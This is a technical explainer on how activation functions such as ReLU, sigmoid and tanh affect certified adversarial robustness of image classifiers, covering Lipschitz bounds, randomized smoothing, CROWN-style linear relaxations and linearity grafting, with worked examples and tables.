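# How activation functions affect the certified robustness of neural networks

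## Certified radius, slopes and how a perturbation grows through layers

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input below a stated size can alter a neural network's prediction. Interest in such guarantees grew out of work in the early 2010s, when research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make a trained classifier err. In Szegedy's image classifiers, the changes were too small to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers then proposed defences that held against the known attacks, and how many of these failed against better-tuned attacks. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every perturbation up to the stated size, including those nobody has tried.

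The strength of the guarantee a network allows depends partly on its activation function. Each neuron computes a pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and then applies a nonlinear function σ to it. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (Lederer, 2021), a survey of the common choices, shows that without σ a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. ReLU, defined as max(0, x), is the standard choice. Older networks mostly used S-shaped functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which rise between two limits and flatten out for large inputs, an effect called saturation.

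A neuron's local slope is the derivative of σ at its current pre-activation. The neuron multiplies a small change in its weighted sum by this slope, so a steep activation passes a perturbation on and a saturated one nearly stops it. But flatter activations do not necessarily give larger guarantees. A small guarantee may arise because the trained network really is sensitive, because the method of proof overestimates its sensitivity, or because training with that activation produced different weights. An experiment that swaps one activation for another usually changes all three at once.

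### What a certificate proves

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x that makes the network predict a different class. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For images with brightness from 0 to 255, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.0 (on a scale where full brightness is 1) could change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand pixels by 8. The same perturbation can have very different sizes in the two norms. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates of a 32 by 32 pixel image with three colours by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit in experiments, gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Certificates in different norms therefore can't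 be compared directly.

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the highest score of any other class. The true robust radius of an input is the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and for most networks nobody can compute it exactly. A certified radius is a distance within which a method has proved that the prediction cannot change, so it is a lower bound on the true radius. A successful attack gives an upper bound, which is the size of its perturbation. If a method certifies a radius of 0.1 and the smallest successful perturbation has size 0.5, the true radius is between the two, and we can't tell from either number alone whether the network is fragile or the proof is weak.

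A classifier can be easy to certify without being robust. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, whose distance to the decision boundary has a simple formula. Its certificate is exact, but the radius is tiny if the margin is tiny. Conversely, there may be no practical way to prove that a hard-to-fool network is robust. Brau and colleagues also note that a certificate guarantees a stable prediction, not a correct one. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method certifies at a given radius.

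### The product of weights and slopes

To see what the activation contributes, follow a small perturbation δ through the network. The first layer multiplies it by the weight matrix W₁. Each neuron then multiplies its own share by its local slope, which amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D₁ with the slopes σ′ on the diagonal. The second layer applies W₂, its neurons apply D₂, and so on. For K linear layers with activations between them, the change in the scores is approximately J(x)δ, where

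J(x) = W_K D_(K−1) W_(K−1) ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

This matrix is the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every input coordinate. The weight matrices are the same for all inputs, but the slope matrices depend on x because x determines the pre-activations. The approximation is accurate only for very small δ. For a δ of any size, multiplying the average Jacobian along the straight path from x to x + δ by δ gives the exact change in the scores, so a bound on the Jacobian along that path also bounds the effect of larger perturbations.

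In a network with one neuron per layer, the weight matrices are single numbers. If three layers each have weight 2 followed by the activation, each layer multiplies a perturbation by 2 and then by the local slope. ReLU and tanh both have a maximum slope of 1, so the three layers multiply a perturbation by at most 2³ = 8. Sigmoid's maximum slope is 1/4, so its limit is (2 × 1/4)³ = 1/8. If the prediction depends on which side of a threshold the output falls, the margin m is the output's distance from that threshold. A perturbation of size r moves the ReLU or tanh output by at most 8r, so every r below m/8 is safe. With sigmoid, every r below 8m is safe, which makes the certified radius 64 times larger for the same weights and margin.

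These gains are upper bounds. At the input x = 1, with no added constants, the pre-activations in the tanh chain are about 2, 1.93 and 1.92. Tanh is saturated at these values, with slopes of roughly 0.071, 0.081 and 0.083, so the actual gain is 0.004, against 8 for ReLU at the same input. A certificate cannot rely on the gain at x = 1 alone, because the slopes change as the perturbation moves the pre-activations, and at x = 0 the tanh chain reaches its full gain of 8. The certificate needs the largest gain over all the inputs the perturbation can reach. Many methods therefore compute, for each neuron, an interval [l, u] that contains its pre-activation for every allowed perturbation, and then bound the slope over that interval.

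The comparison also held the weights fixed, whereas training changes them. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) contains an exact counterexample to the idea that sigmoid's small slope makes a network safe. Since tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1, a sigmoid network computes the same function as a tanh network if the weights between its hidden neurons are four times larger and its constants are suitably adjusted. In the three-layer chain, sigmoid weights of 4, 8 and 8 with a doubled and shifted output reproduce the tanh chain with weights of 2, so the gain is again 8 and the network is equally sensitive to attack.

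Only experiments can show whether training fully compensates, but equal maximum slopes do not imply equal sensitivity. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trained networks of the same architecture on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ReLU and with leaky ReLU, a variant that keeps a slope for negative inputs. The leaky networks were more sensitive by the worst-case measure defined below, although the usual leaky ReLU also has a maximum slope of 1. Training can also change which part of the activation curve neurons use. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), ReLU networks under a limit on their total gain ended up with more positive activations, and ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs.

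The same Jacobian also affects how well a network trains. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, 2017) reports that networks with S-shaped activations can start with a Jacobian that stretches all directions by nearly the same factor if their weight matrices are orthogonal, but ReLU networks cannot. Networks that started this way learned orders of magnitude faster than those that did not. Changing the activation therefore changes training as well as the slopes, and a comparison of two trained networks includes both effects.

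### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The worst-case gain of a whole network is its Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number such that the scores of any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) expresses L as the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector, taken over all inputs. This formula still applies to ReLU networks, even though ReLU has no derivative at zero, because a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere.

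Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turn this constant into a certificate. If an input has margin m, then no perturbation of ℓ2 size below

r = m / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction. The √2 comes from comparing two scores. A perturbation of size r moves the vector of scores by at most L·r, and the worst direction for the margin lowers the winning score and raises a rival by equal amounts, which changes their difference by √2 times the length of the move. With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the certified radius is 0.14. For the ℓ∞ norm, Brau and colleagues give the same formula with 2 in place of √2 and with L measured in ℓ∞, because there both scores can move by the full amount.

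Everything now depends on finding L, or at least a number that is certainly no smaller. The cheapest way is to multiply the worst case of each layer:

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · ‖W_(K−1)‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖ · (maximum slope)^(K−1).

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For an activation with maximum slope 1, the bound is the product of the weight norms. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) tracks these norms in a residual network and a ten-layer ReLU network during training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The norms often rise well above 1 at every layer, so their product grows exponentially with depth.

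The true Lipschitz constant need not grow with the product of the layers' norms. Suppose W₁ stretches one direction by 10 and shrinks another to a tenth, while W₂ does the reverse. The product of their norms is 100, but applied in sequence they stretch nothing. An activation between them can change this alignment only to a limited extent, because its diagonal matrix of slopes can shrink individual coordinates but cannot rotate a vector freely. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised case with slopes between 0 and 1, wide layers, random directions of greatest stretch, and one dominant direction per matrix. In that case, each activation layer makes the bound too large by a factor of about π, so the bound for five linear layers is roughly 100 times too large. They present this as the best improvement to hope for from a sharper method, since real layers have neither independent directions nor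 a single dominant one.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also measured a large gap, roughly eightyfold, between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack on an ordinarily trained network. They split it into three factors. Their layer-wise bound was 39.9 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere in the input space. Searching only near each data point lowered that gradient by a factor of just 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 remained between the local figure and the size of the smallest successful attack. The split is approximate because the gradient search gives only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants, but most of the gap comes from multiplying the bounds across layers.

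In deeper networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's local Lipschitz constant. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre et al., 2025) estimated the local constant of ResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers, at 235, while the layer product was 2.34 × 10¹⁰. Training on inputs with strong random noise lowered the estimate to 3.8 but raised the product to 1.32 × 10¹¹, so a certificate based on the product would have made the smoother network look more fragile. For LiResNet, an architecture built to keep its Lipschitz constant small, the local estimate was 22 and the product was 37. The local figures come from a search and are not proof by themselves, but an incomplete search is unlikely to explain a gap of eight orders of magnitude.

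### Slopes and curvatures of ten activations

Certification repeatedly uses two properties of an activation. One is its maximum slope, which is a factor in the layer product. The other is its curvature, the largest absolute value of the second derivative σ″, which limits how fast the slope can change as the pre-activation changes. The table gives both for the standard form of each function, computed from the formulas. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

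| Activation | Formula | Maximum slope | Curvature, max \|σ″\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 | 0 except at the kink, where σ″ does not exist |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| tanh | (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)) | 1 | 0.77 |
| arctan | arctan(x) | 1 | 0.65 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^x) | 1 (limit for large x) | 0.25 |
| ELU | x for x > 0, otherwise e^x − 1 | 1 | 1 (limit just below zero) |
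| GELU | x · Φ(x) | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Swish | x · sigmoid(x) | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Mish | x · tanh(ln(1 + e^x)) | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| LiSHT | x · tanh(x) | 1.20 | 2 |

The slopes of sigmoid, GELU and Swish agree with the list in Luo (2025), *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*. Some papers, including Scaman and Virmaux's, give sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) correct to 1/4 in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A bound that uses 1 is still valid, but each sigmoid layer inflates it by a factor of four. In the three-layer chain, this would reduce the certified radius from 8m to m/8 for the same network.

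GELU, Swish, Mish and LiSHT all have maximum slopes above 1, and the small excess compounds across layers. With the same weights, the layer product for twenty GELU layers is about 11 times that for twenty ReLU layers. A perturbation would actually grow by this extra factor only if the neurons in all twenty layers had pre-activations of about 1.41, where GELU's slope is greatest.

Slope and curvature can also vary separately. Softplus has a version with adjustable sharpness α, ln(1 + e^(αx))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. Its maximum slope is 1 for every α, but its curvature is α/4, as Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) calculate in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. The corresponding version of Swish has curvature α/2. The table's entries are for α = 1, and statements about the curvature of softplus or Swish mean little without the value of α.

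### Four kinds of proof

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation size, and tries to prove that no perturbation up to that size can change the prediction. The main kinds of verifier use the shape of the activation function in different ways.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron forward through the layers. For a weighted sum, it computes the smallest and largest values that the incoming intervals allow. For an increasing activation σ, it replaces [l, u] with [σ(l), σ(u)]. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it ignores how neurons' values depend on one another. For example, the difference between two neurons with identical inputs to σ is always zero, but their separate intervals allow a difference of up to σ(u) − σ(l) in either direction. Such errors accumulate, and the intervals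 tend to widen with depth.

Linear relaxation keeps more of these connections. On each pre-activation interval, the verifier bounds the activation between two straight lines, one above it and one below. It can then carry linear expressions through many layers before inserting any numbers, as the verifier CROWN does when it works backward from the scores to the input. A wider gap between the lines makes the bounds looser. On an interval of width w, the straight line through the endpoints of a smooth activation differs from the curve by at most max |σ″| · w²/8, so narrow intervals and low curvature both keep the gap small. For ReLU with its kink in the middle of the interval, the maximum difference is w/4, which shrinks more slowly as the interval narrows.

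A Lipschitz bound summarises the network in a single number, L, which the margin formula uses for every input. Once L has been calculated, certifying an input takes only one ordinary run of the network. The crudest bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Methods such as LipSDP refine it by using both the smallest and largest slopes an activation can take and by analysing neighbouring layers together. A network can also be built as 1-Lipschitz, from layers that cannot lengthen any perturbation, so that the product is at most one. Training then has to produce large margins under that restriction.

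Complete verification always ends in a proof of robustness or a counterexample. This is possible for ReLU because each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to verify. However, the number of combinations can double with each neuron, and the problem is NP-complete, which Brau and colleagues give as the reason most current work accepts incomplete methods. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 activations, and only when training had limited what the networks could express. Smooth activations can't be divided into a finite set of linear cases, so a verifier has to split their intervals into ever smaller pieces. When complete verification does finish, repeating it at different perturbation sizes narrows down the true robust radius, so a small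 radius reflects a weakness in the network rather than in the verifier.

### Why the slope drops out of randomized smoothing

One widely used certificate makes no reference to the activation at all. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier f by a new one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that f predicts most often. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation of ℓ2 size below

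R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the smoothed prediction. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

This is a margin certificate in another form. Averaging any function f over Gaussian noise and then applying Φ⁻¹ gives a score with Lipschitz constant at most 1/s. A perturbation of size r can lower the leading class's transformed score by at most r/s and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so the gap cannot close before r reaches R. This limit on the slope comes from the noise, and the theorem assumes nothing about f, so the certificate holds whether f contains ReLU, sigmoid or a step function with no usable slope. R is also the largest radius that can be certified from these probabilities alone, because for any longer perturbation there is some classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes.

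The activation affects the certified radius only through p_A, the share of noisy copies of an input that the network assigns to the leading class. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the runner-up class gets all the remaining copies, a network that assigns 90% of the copies to the leading class has a certified radius of 0.64, and one that assigns 99% has a radius of 1.16. If two activations led to these two networks, the difference in radius would come entirely from what the networks learned. The certificate is also probabilistic, because p_A has to be estimated by sampling, but the user can make the chance of error as small as desired by drawing more samples.

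Delattre and colleagues derive a certified radius that uses the Lipschitz constant of the underlying classifier, which bounds its slope, together with the noise. This radius exceeds the standard one most clearly when the noise is weak and the classifier is unsure, and the two converge when confidence is high or the noise is strong. The theorem is sound, but the radii in their experiments are not yet certificates because they rest on estimated local Lipschitz constants. These radii do help explain why smoothed networks withstand attacks beyond their certified radius.

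## ReLU: neurons whose sign is undecided

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a verifier that bounds activations with straight lines can often represent it exactly. If a neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u] lies above zero, the neuron is on for every allowed perturbation and its output equals its pre-activation. If the interval lies below zero, the output is always 0. In both cases the upper and lower lines coincide with the function, so all the error of a linear relaxation comes from unstable neurons, whose intervals contain zero.

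The share of unstable neurons depends on the network and tends to rise with the size of the perturbation. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that about 16% of neurons were unstable in a small convolutional network trained and tested on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255. At 8/255, the figure for the same architecture was 37%. Some of these neurons may never change sign, because a neuron counts as unstable whenever the verifier can't rule out a change. Loose intervals in early layers therefore produce more unstable neurons in later ones.

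### Two lines for one neuron

If a neuron's pre-activation y lies in [−1, 3], the tightest straight line above ReLU joins (−1, 0) and (3, 3), which gives 0.75(y + 1). For a general interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the line is u(y − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be any line ay with a slope a between 0 and 1, since all of these stay at or below ReLU. On [−1, 3], the area between the upper and lower lines is 6 − 4a.

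Fast-Lin, a verifier introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), gives both lines the same slope, here 0.75, which encloses an area of 3. A lower slope of 1 reduces the area to 2, and a slope of 0 raises it to 6. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), Zhang, Weng and colleagues proposed that their verifier, CROWN, choose the lower slope adaptively, using 1 if u is at least |l| and 0 otherwise. Slope 1 is exact on the positive part of the interval and slope 0 on the negative part, so this rule makes the lower line exact on the longer part, which always gives the smallest area. On the mirrored interval [−3, 1], slope 0 encloses an area of 2 and slope 1 an area of 6.

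### From the margin back to the input

CROWN uses these lines to bound the margin from below. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. This leaves a linear expression in the layer's pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN substitutes those sums and collects the terms so that each earlier neuron has a single coefficient, which lets contributions with opposite signs cancel. It repeats the procedure until only input coordinates remain.

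The last step is to minimize the linear expression over all perturbations of size ε, which can be done exactly. For the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum is the value at the unperturbed input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If this minimum is positive, the prediction cannot change to the rival class. The lines depend on the pre-activation intervals, so CROWN first runs the same backward procedure for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, starting from the first. To find a certified radius, it repeats the calculation for different values of ε.

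A network with one input x and two hidden neurons is enough to show the effect of the lower slope. Let x range from −2 to 2, and let the margin be

ReLU(x + 1) − 0.5 · ReLU(x + 2) + 0.8.

The first neuron has the interval [−1, 3] from above. The second has the interval [0, 4], so its output is exactly x + 2. The first neuron's weight is positive, so CROWN inserts the lower line a(x + 1) and obtains

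margin ≥ (a − 0.5)x + a − 0.2.

The true minimum of the margin is 0.3, at x = −1, so the prediction is robust. Whether the verifier can prove this depends on a.

| Lower slope a | Enclosed area | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (adaptive rule) | 2 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 (Fast-Lin) | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 6 | −1.2 |

The slope that minimizes the area fails here, while Fast-Lin's slope succeeds and a slope of 0.5 gives the exact answer. Area measures one neuron's error in isolation, but the final bound also depends on how that error combines with the rest of the network.

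The adaptive rule is still a good default. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin on 100 images per network, certifying each image against one randomly chosen wrong class. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified radius rose by 19% in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) and by 21% in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, it rose by 26% in all three norms. Both verifiers analysed the same weights, so the whole gain came from tighter bounds.

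### Optimising the lower slope

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed rule with an optimisation now known as α-CROWN. It treats the lower slope of every unstable neuron as a variable α between 0 and 1, and adjusts these slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. If a step takes a slope outside this range, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest limit. Every slope in the range gives a valid lower line, so the optimisation can stop at any point and still return a proven bound. In the small network above, it would move a towards 0.5.

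The usual alternative was linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. If the pre-activation intervals are fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as a linear program. But α-CROWN also recomputes the intervals with the new slopes. Narrower intervals allow tighter lines in later layers, so the final bound can be tighter than that of a linear program built on the original intervals. Xu and colleagues observed this in practice, and their method was also 10 to 100 times faster because it runs on graphics processors.

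### Splitting a neuron into on and off

If the bound is still too loose, a verifier can split an unstable neuron into two cases, one where its pre-activation is at least zero and one where it is negative. ReLU is exactly linear in each case. The verifier bounds both cases and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. This method, called branch and bound, succeeds when it has proved every case and stops if it finds a counterexample. Only unstable neurons need splitting, so their number largely determines how much computation complete verification takes.

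Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound is incomplete if it relies only on bounds such as CROWN's, because they leave out the conditions that define each case. In the small network, splitting the first neuron gives the cases x ≥ −1 and x < −1, and the true minimum is 0.3 in both. CROWN fixes the neuron as on or off but still minimises over the full range from −2 to 2. It returns −0.2 for the first case and −1.2 for the second, with no unstable neuron left to split. When the fast bounds stop improving, Xu and colleagues' verifier therefore switches to linear programming, which keeps the conditions. A later version, β-CROWN, includes them in the optimisation and needs no linear programming.

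The fast bounds greatly reduced verification time. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, a verifier that used linear programming took 2,855 seconds per problem on average and reached the one-hour limit on 54% of problems. Xu and colleagues' verifier, using the same basic rule for choosing neurons to split, took 82 seconds on average and reached the limit on 1.6%. It examined about four times as many cases, but each took much less time.

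### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Without splitting, better slopes can tighten the bounds only up to a limit. The tightest convex region around ReLU on an interval is a triangle, bounded by the upper line and both lower lines, 0 and y. For the interval [−1, 3] its area is 1.5, compared with 2 for the upper line and the best single lower line. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of verifiers, including Fast-Lin and CROWN, can never do better than the triangle applied to every neuron. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute this optimum and find out whether the limit matters in practice.

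Salman and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on adversarial examples, and an attack of ℓ∞ size 0.1 caused errors on 16% of test images. A fast relaxation left 71% of images without a proof of robustness, the optimal triangle relaxation left 62%, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit left 34%. So for at least 27% of the images, a proof exists but no verifier in this family of relaxations can find it. The gap was much smaller for a network of the same architecture that they trained to keep a relaxed bound tight. The triangle relaxation left 17% of images unproved, and the exact solver left 14%. How loose a relaxation is therefore depends on the trained weights as well as on the activation.

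The loss arises because the triangle treats each neuron's error as independent of the others. Like interval bounds, triangles overestimate the difference between two identical neurons. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, they narrow the bounds from ±1 to ±0.5, but they still allow the two copies to take different values for the same x. Getting the correct answer, 0, requires a constraint that links the two neurons.

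The triangle also discards information about a neuron's individual inputs. For example, the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the result cannot exceed 1. The triangle uses only the range of x₁ − x₂, which is −1 to 1, so its upper bound is 1.5. Adding the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ lowers the bound to the correct value of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used tighter constraints on single neurons to get past the triangle's limit without considering several neurons jointly.

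*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proved that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, however its layers are arranged.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Relaxing neurons jointly solves both of these examples, but no number of joint constraints can make the analysis exact for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026 with computer-checked proofs. The result holds even for an ideal relaxation that finds the tightest convex region for all neurons in a layer at once.

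A construction from the proof shows why. Let an input t range from −1 to 1, and let two neurons compute ReLU(t + 1) and ReLU(t). As t increases, their outputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). This path bends at (1, 0), but any convex region that contains it also contains the straight line between its endpoints, including the point (1, 0.5), which the neurons never output. Suppose the following layers add the first output's distance from 1 to the second output's distance from 0.5. This sum is at least 0.5 everywhere on the path but 0 at the unreachable point, so the relaxation cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Scaling up the final weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

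Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. If it covers any fixed fraction of the depth below 100%, Mao and colleagues can insert layers that copy their input until the two relevant parts of the network are too far apart to be relaxed together. They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh, so the limit comes from convex relaxation in general, not from ReLU's kink.

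Joint relaxation still has two theoretical advantages over the triangle. First, any function that a ReLU network can compute can be computed by some ReLU network for which the ideal layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The general construction of this network isn't practical, because it needs the exact output bounds in advance. Second, in branch and bound, the worst-case number of cases is never higher with the ideal relaxation than with single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it is exponentially lower. The ideal relaxation takes a lot of computation for large networks, so the time saved depends on finding approximations that take less.

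### Training away unstable neurons

Another approach is to train the network so that fewer neurons need a relaxation. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) uses a training objective that favors neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the perturbation range. Making the weights sparse was enough to make some previously intractable verification problems tractable, and the stability term made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

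Linearity grafting goes further and replaces ReLU with a straight line, ax + b, in some neurons. Chen and colleagues start with a network trained on adversarial examples and choose the neurons that are unstable for the most images and matter least to the output. Each chosen neuron has its own a and b, which further training adjusts together with the weights. A straight line needs no relaxation, so a grafted neuron causes no relaxation error even if its pre-activation changes sign.

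Grafting half the neurons of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network raised verified accuracy at 2/255 from 1.3% to 39.1%. Verified accuracy is the certified accuracy that a complete verifier establishes within its time limit. The share of unstable neurons fell from 17.8% to 4.3%. Standard accuracy, measured on unperturbed images, fell from 84.9% to 62.2%, and accuracy under attack fell from 68.1% to 47.7%. The grafted network was therefore easier to attack, and its verified accuracy rose only because the verifier could prove far more of its remaining robustness.

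Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead choose the neurons in each layer that are most often unstable. They give priority to those with a wide pre-activation interval and a large weight into the next layer, since these contribute most to the error in that layer. They also add a slope loss to the training objective. For an unstable neuron, it depends on the slope of the upper line, s = u/(u − l), which is 0.75 for the interval [−1, 3]. A slope near 1 means that the neuron is almost always on, and a slope near 0 that it is almost always off.

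Han and Kim describe the loss as pushing s away from 1/2 towards 0 or 1. However, their printed formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), falls steadily as s goes from 1 to 0, so minimising it favours neurons that are off. Replacing (1 − s)² with (1 − 2s)² would make the formula match their description.

The table compares both methods on the same small CIFAR-10 architecture at 8/255. All figures are percentages.

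| Network | Verified accuracy | Unstable neurons | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grafting | 0.3 | 37.4 | 66.5 | 34.2 |
| Original grafting, half the neurons | 4.7 | 12.4 | 58.9 | 31.3 |
| Original grafting, 80% of neurons | 14.9 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 27.3 |
| Lipschitz-aware grafting | 15.7 | 14.3 | 52.9 | 29.5 |
| Lipschitz-aware grafting with slope loss | 21.4 | 3.7 | 49.8 | 29.6 |

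Han and Kim use the 4.7% verified accuracy in the second row as their baseline. Their choice of neurons raised it to 15.7%, even though the share of unstable neurons rose slightly, from 12.4% to 14.3%. The number of unstable neurons is therefore a poor predictor of verified accuracy by itself, because a few with wide intervals and large weights can lower it more than many with narrow intervals. Adding the slope loss cut the share of unstable neurons to 3.7% and raised verified accuracy to 21.4%. Over both steps, standard accuracy fell by nine percentage points. The original method reaches 14.9% verified accuracy with more grafting, which is a stronger baseline than 4.7%, but Lipschitz-aware grafting without the slope loss has higher verified and standard accuracy.

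Han and Kim attribute the gains to a smaller local Lipschitz constant, but their proofs define this constant as the width of the computed output bounds divided by the width of the input range. That ratio falls whenever the bounds tighten, even if the network's true sensitivity stays the same. Accuracy under attack was slightly lower than with the original half-grafted network, which also suggests that tighter bounds explain most of the improvement.

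On MNIST, Lipschitz-aware grafting did worse than the original grafting, with a verified accuracy of 81.8% against 95.3% when both used a stability loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best method that optimises certified bounds during training reached 58.3% on the small architecture, while Lipschitz-aware grafting reached 52.0% with the slope loss. Without that loss it reached 51.6%, but needed only about a fifth of the training time.

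Grafting can also help activations that are curved everywhere, since a straight line removes their relaxation error too, but there is little evidence so far. In a three-layer sigmoid network, Chen and colleagues raised verified accuracy only from 38.6% to 39.5%, which they attributed to the verifier's limited support for activations other than ReLU. At 2/255, Han and Kim tested their method without the slope loss and reported that verified accuracy rose from 41.5% to 43.1% for sigmoid and from 40.2% to 46.1% for tanh. Standard accuracy fell by about two percentage points for both. They ran the verifier on 1,000 images per network, so the sigmoid gain is 16 images.

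## Sigmoid, tanh and arctan: what the CROWN comparison shows

A ReLU neuron adds no relaxation error unless its pre-activation interval contains zero. Sigmoid, tanh and arctan curve almost everywhere, so every neuron that uses them adds some error. CROWN can still verify such networks, because its backward pass only needs one line above the activation and one below. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used it to compare all three with ReLU. In their main results, ReLU networks had the largest average certified radii, sigmoid came second, and tanh and arctan had much smaller radii than either. Maximum slope doesn't explain this order, since it is 1 for ReLU, tanh and arctan and 1/4 for sigmoid.

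### Lines above and below an S-shaped curve

All three S-shaped functions bend upwards (are convex) for negative inputs and bend downwards (are concave) for positive ones. Where a curve is concave, the chord between an interval's endpoints lies below the curve, and every tangent lies above both. CROWN therefore uses the chord as the lower line and a tangent as the upper line when the interval lies above zero, and swaps them when the interval lies below zero. For tanh on [0, 2], the chord has slope 0.48. The parallel tangent touches the curve at x = 0.91, and the vertical gap between the two lines is 0.28.

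If the interval crosses zero, the chord may cut through the curve. CROWN's upper line then passes through the curve's left endpoint and is tangent to the curve at some point d on the concave side. The lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent to the curve on the convex side. The tangent point d has no simple formula, so CROWN finds it by binary search.

These lines can be loose at the far end of the interval. For tanh on [−1, 3], the upper line meets the curve at x = −1, where tanh is −0.76, and touches it again at x = 0.46. It then rises to 2.50 at x = 3, although tanh never exceeds 1. The line is a valid bound, but any later calculation that depends on the neuron's largest output gets a value that is much too high.

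### Interval width and saturation

The next table gives the vertical distance between the upper and lower lines, computed from the formulas, with the two lines chosen parallel.

| Pre-activation interval | ReLU | tanh | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.0013 |
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0.082 | 0.0071 |
| [1, 2] | 0 | 0.043 | 0.012 |
| [2, 3] | 0 | 0.0073 | 0.0075 |
| [3, 4] | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |
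| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.0092 |
| [−3, 3] | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

The first five intervals all have width 1. For tanh, the distance is about eighty times smaller on [3, 4] than on [0, 1], because the saturated curve is almost a straight line. The distance is also small on [−0.5, 0.5], where tanh is steepest, because the curve bends very little near its inflection point. A steep activation can therefore be easy to enclose.

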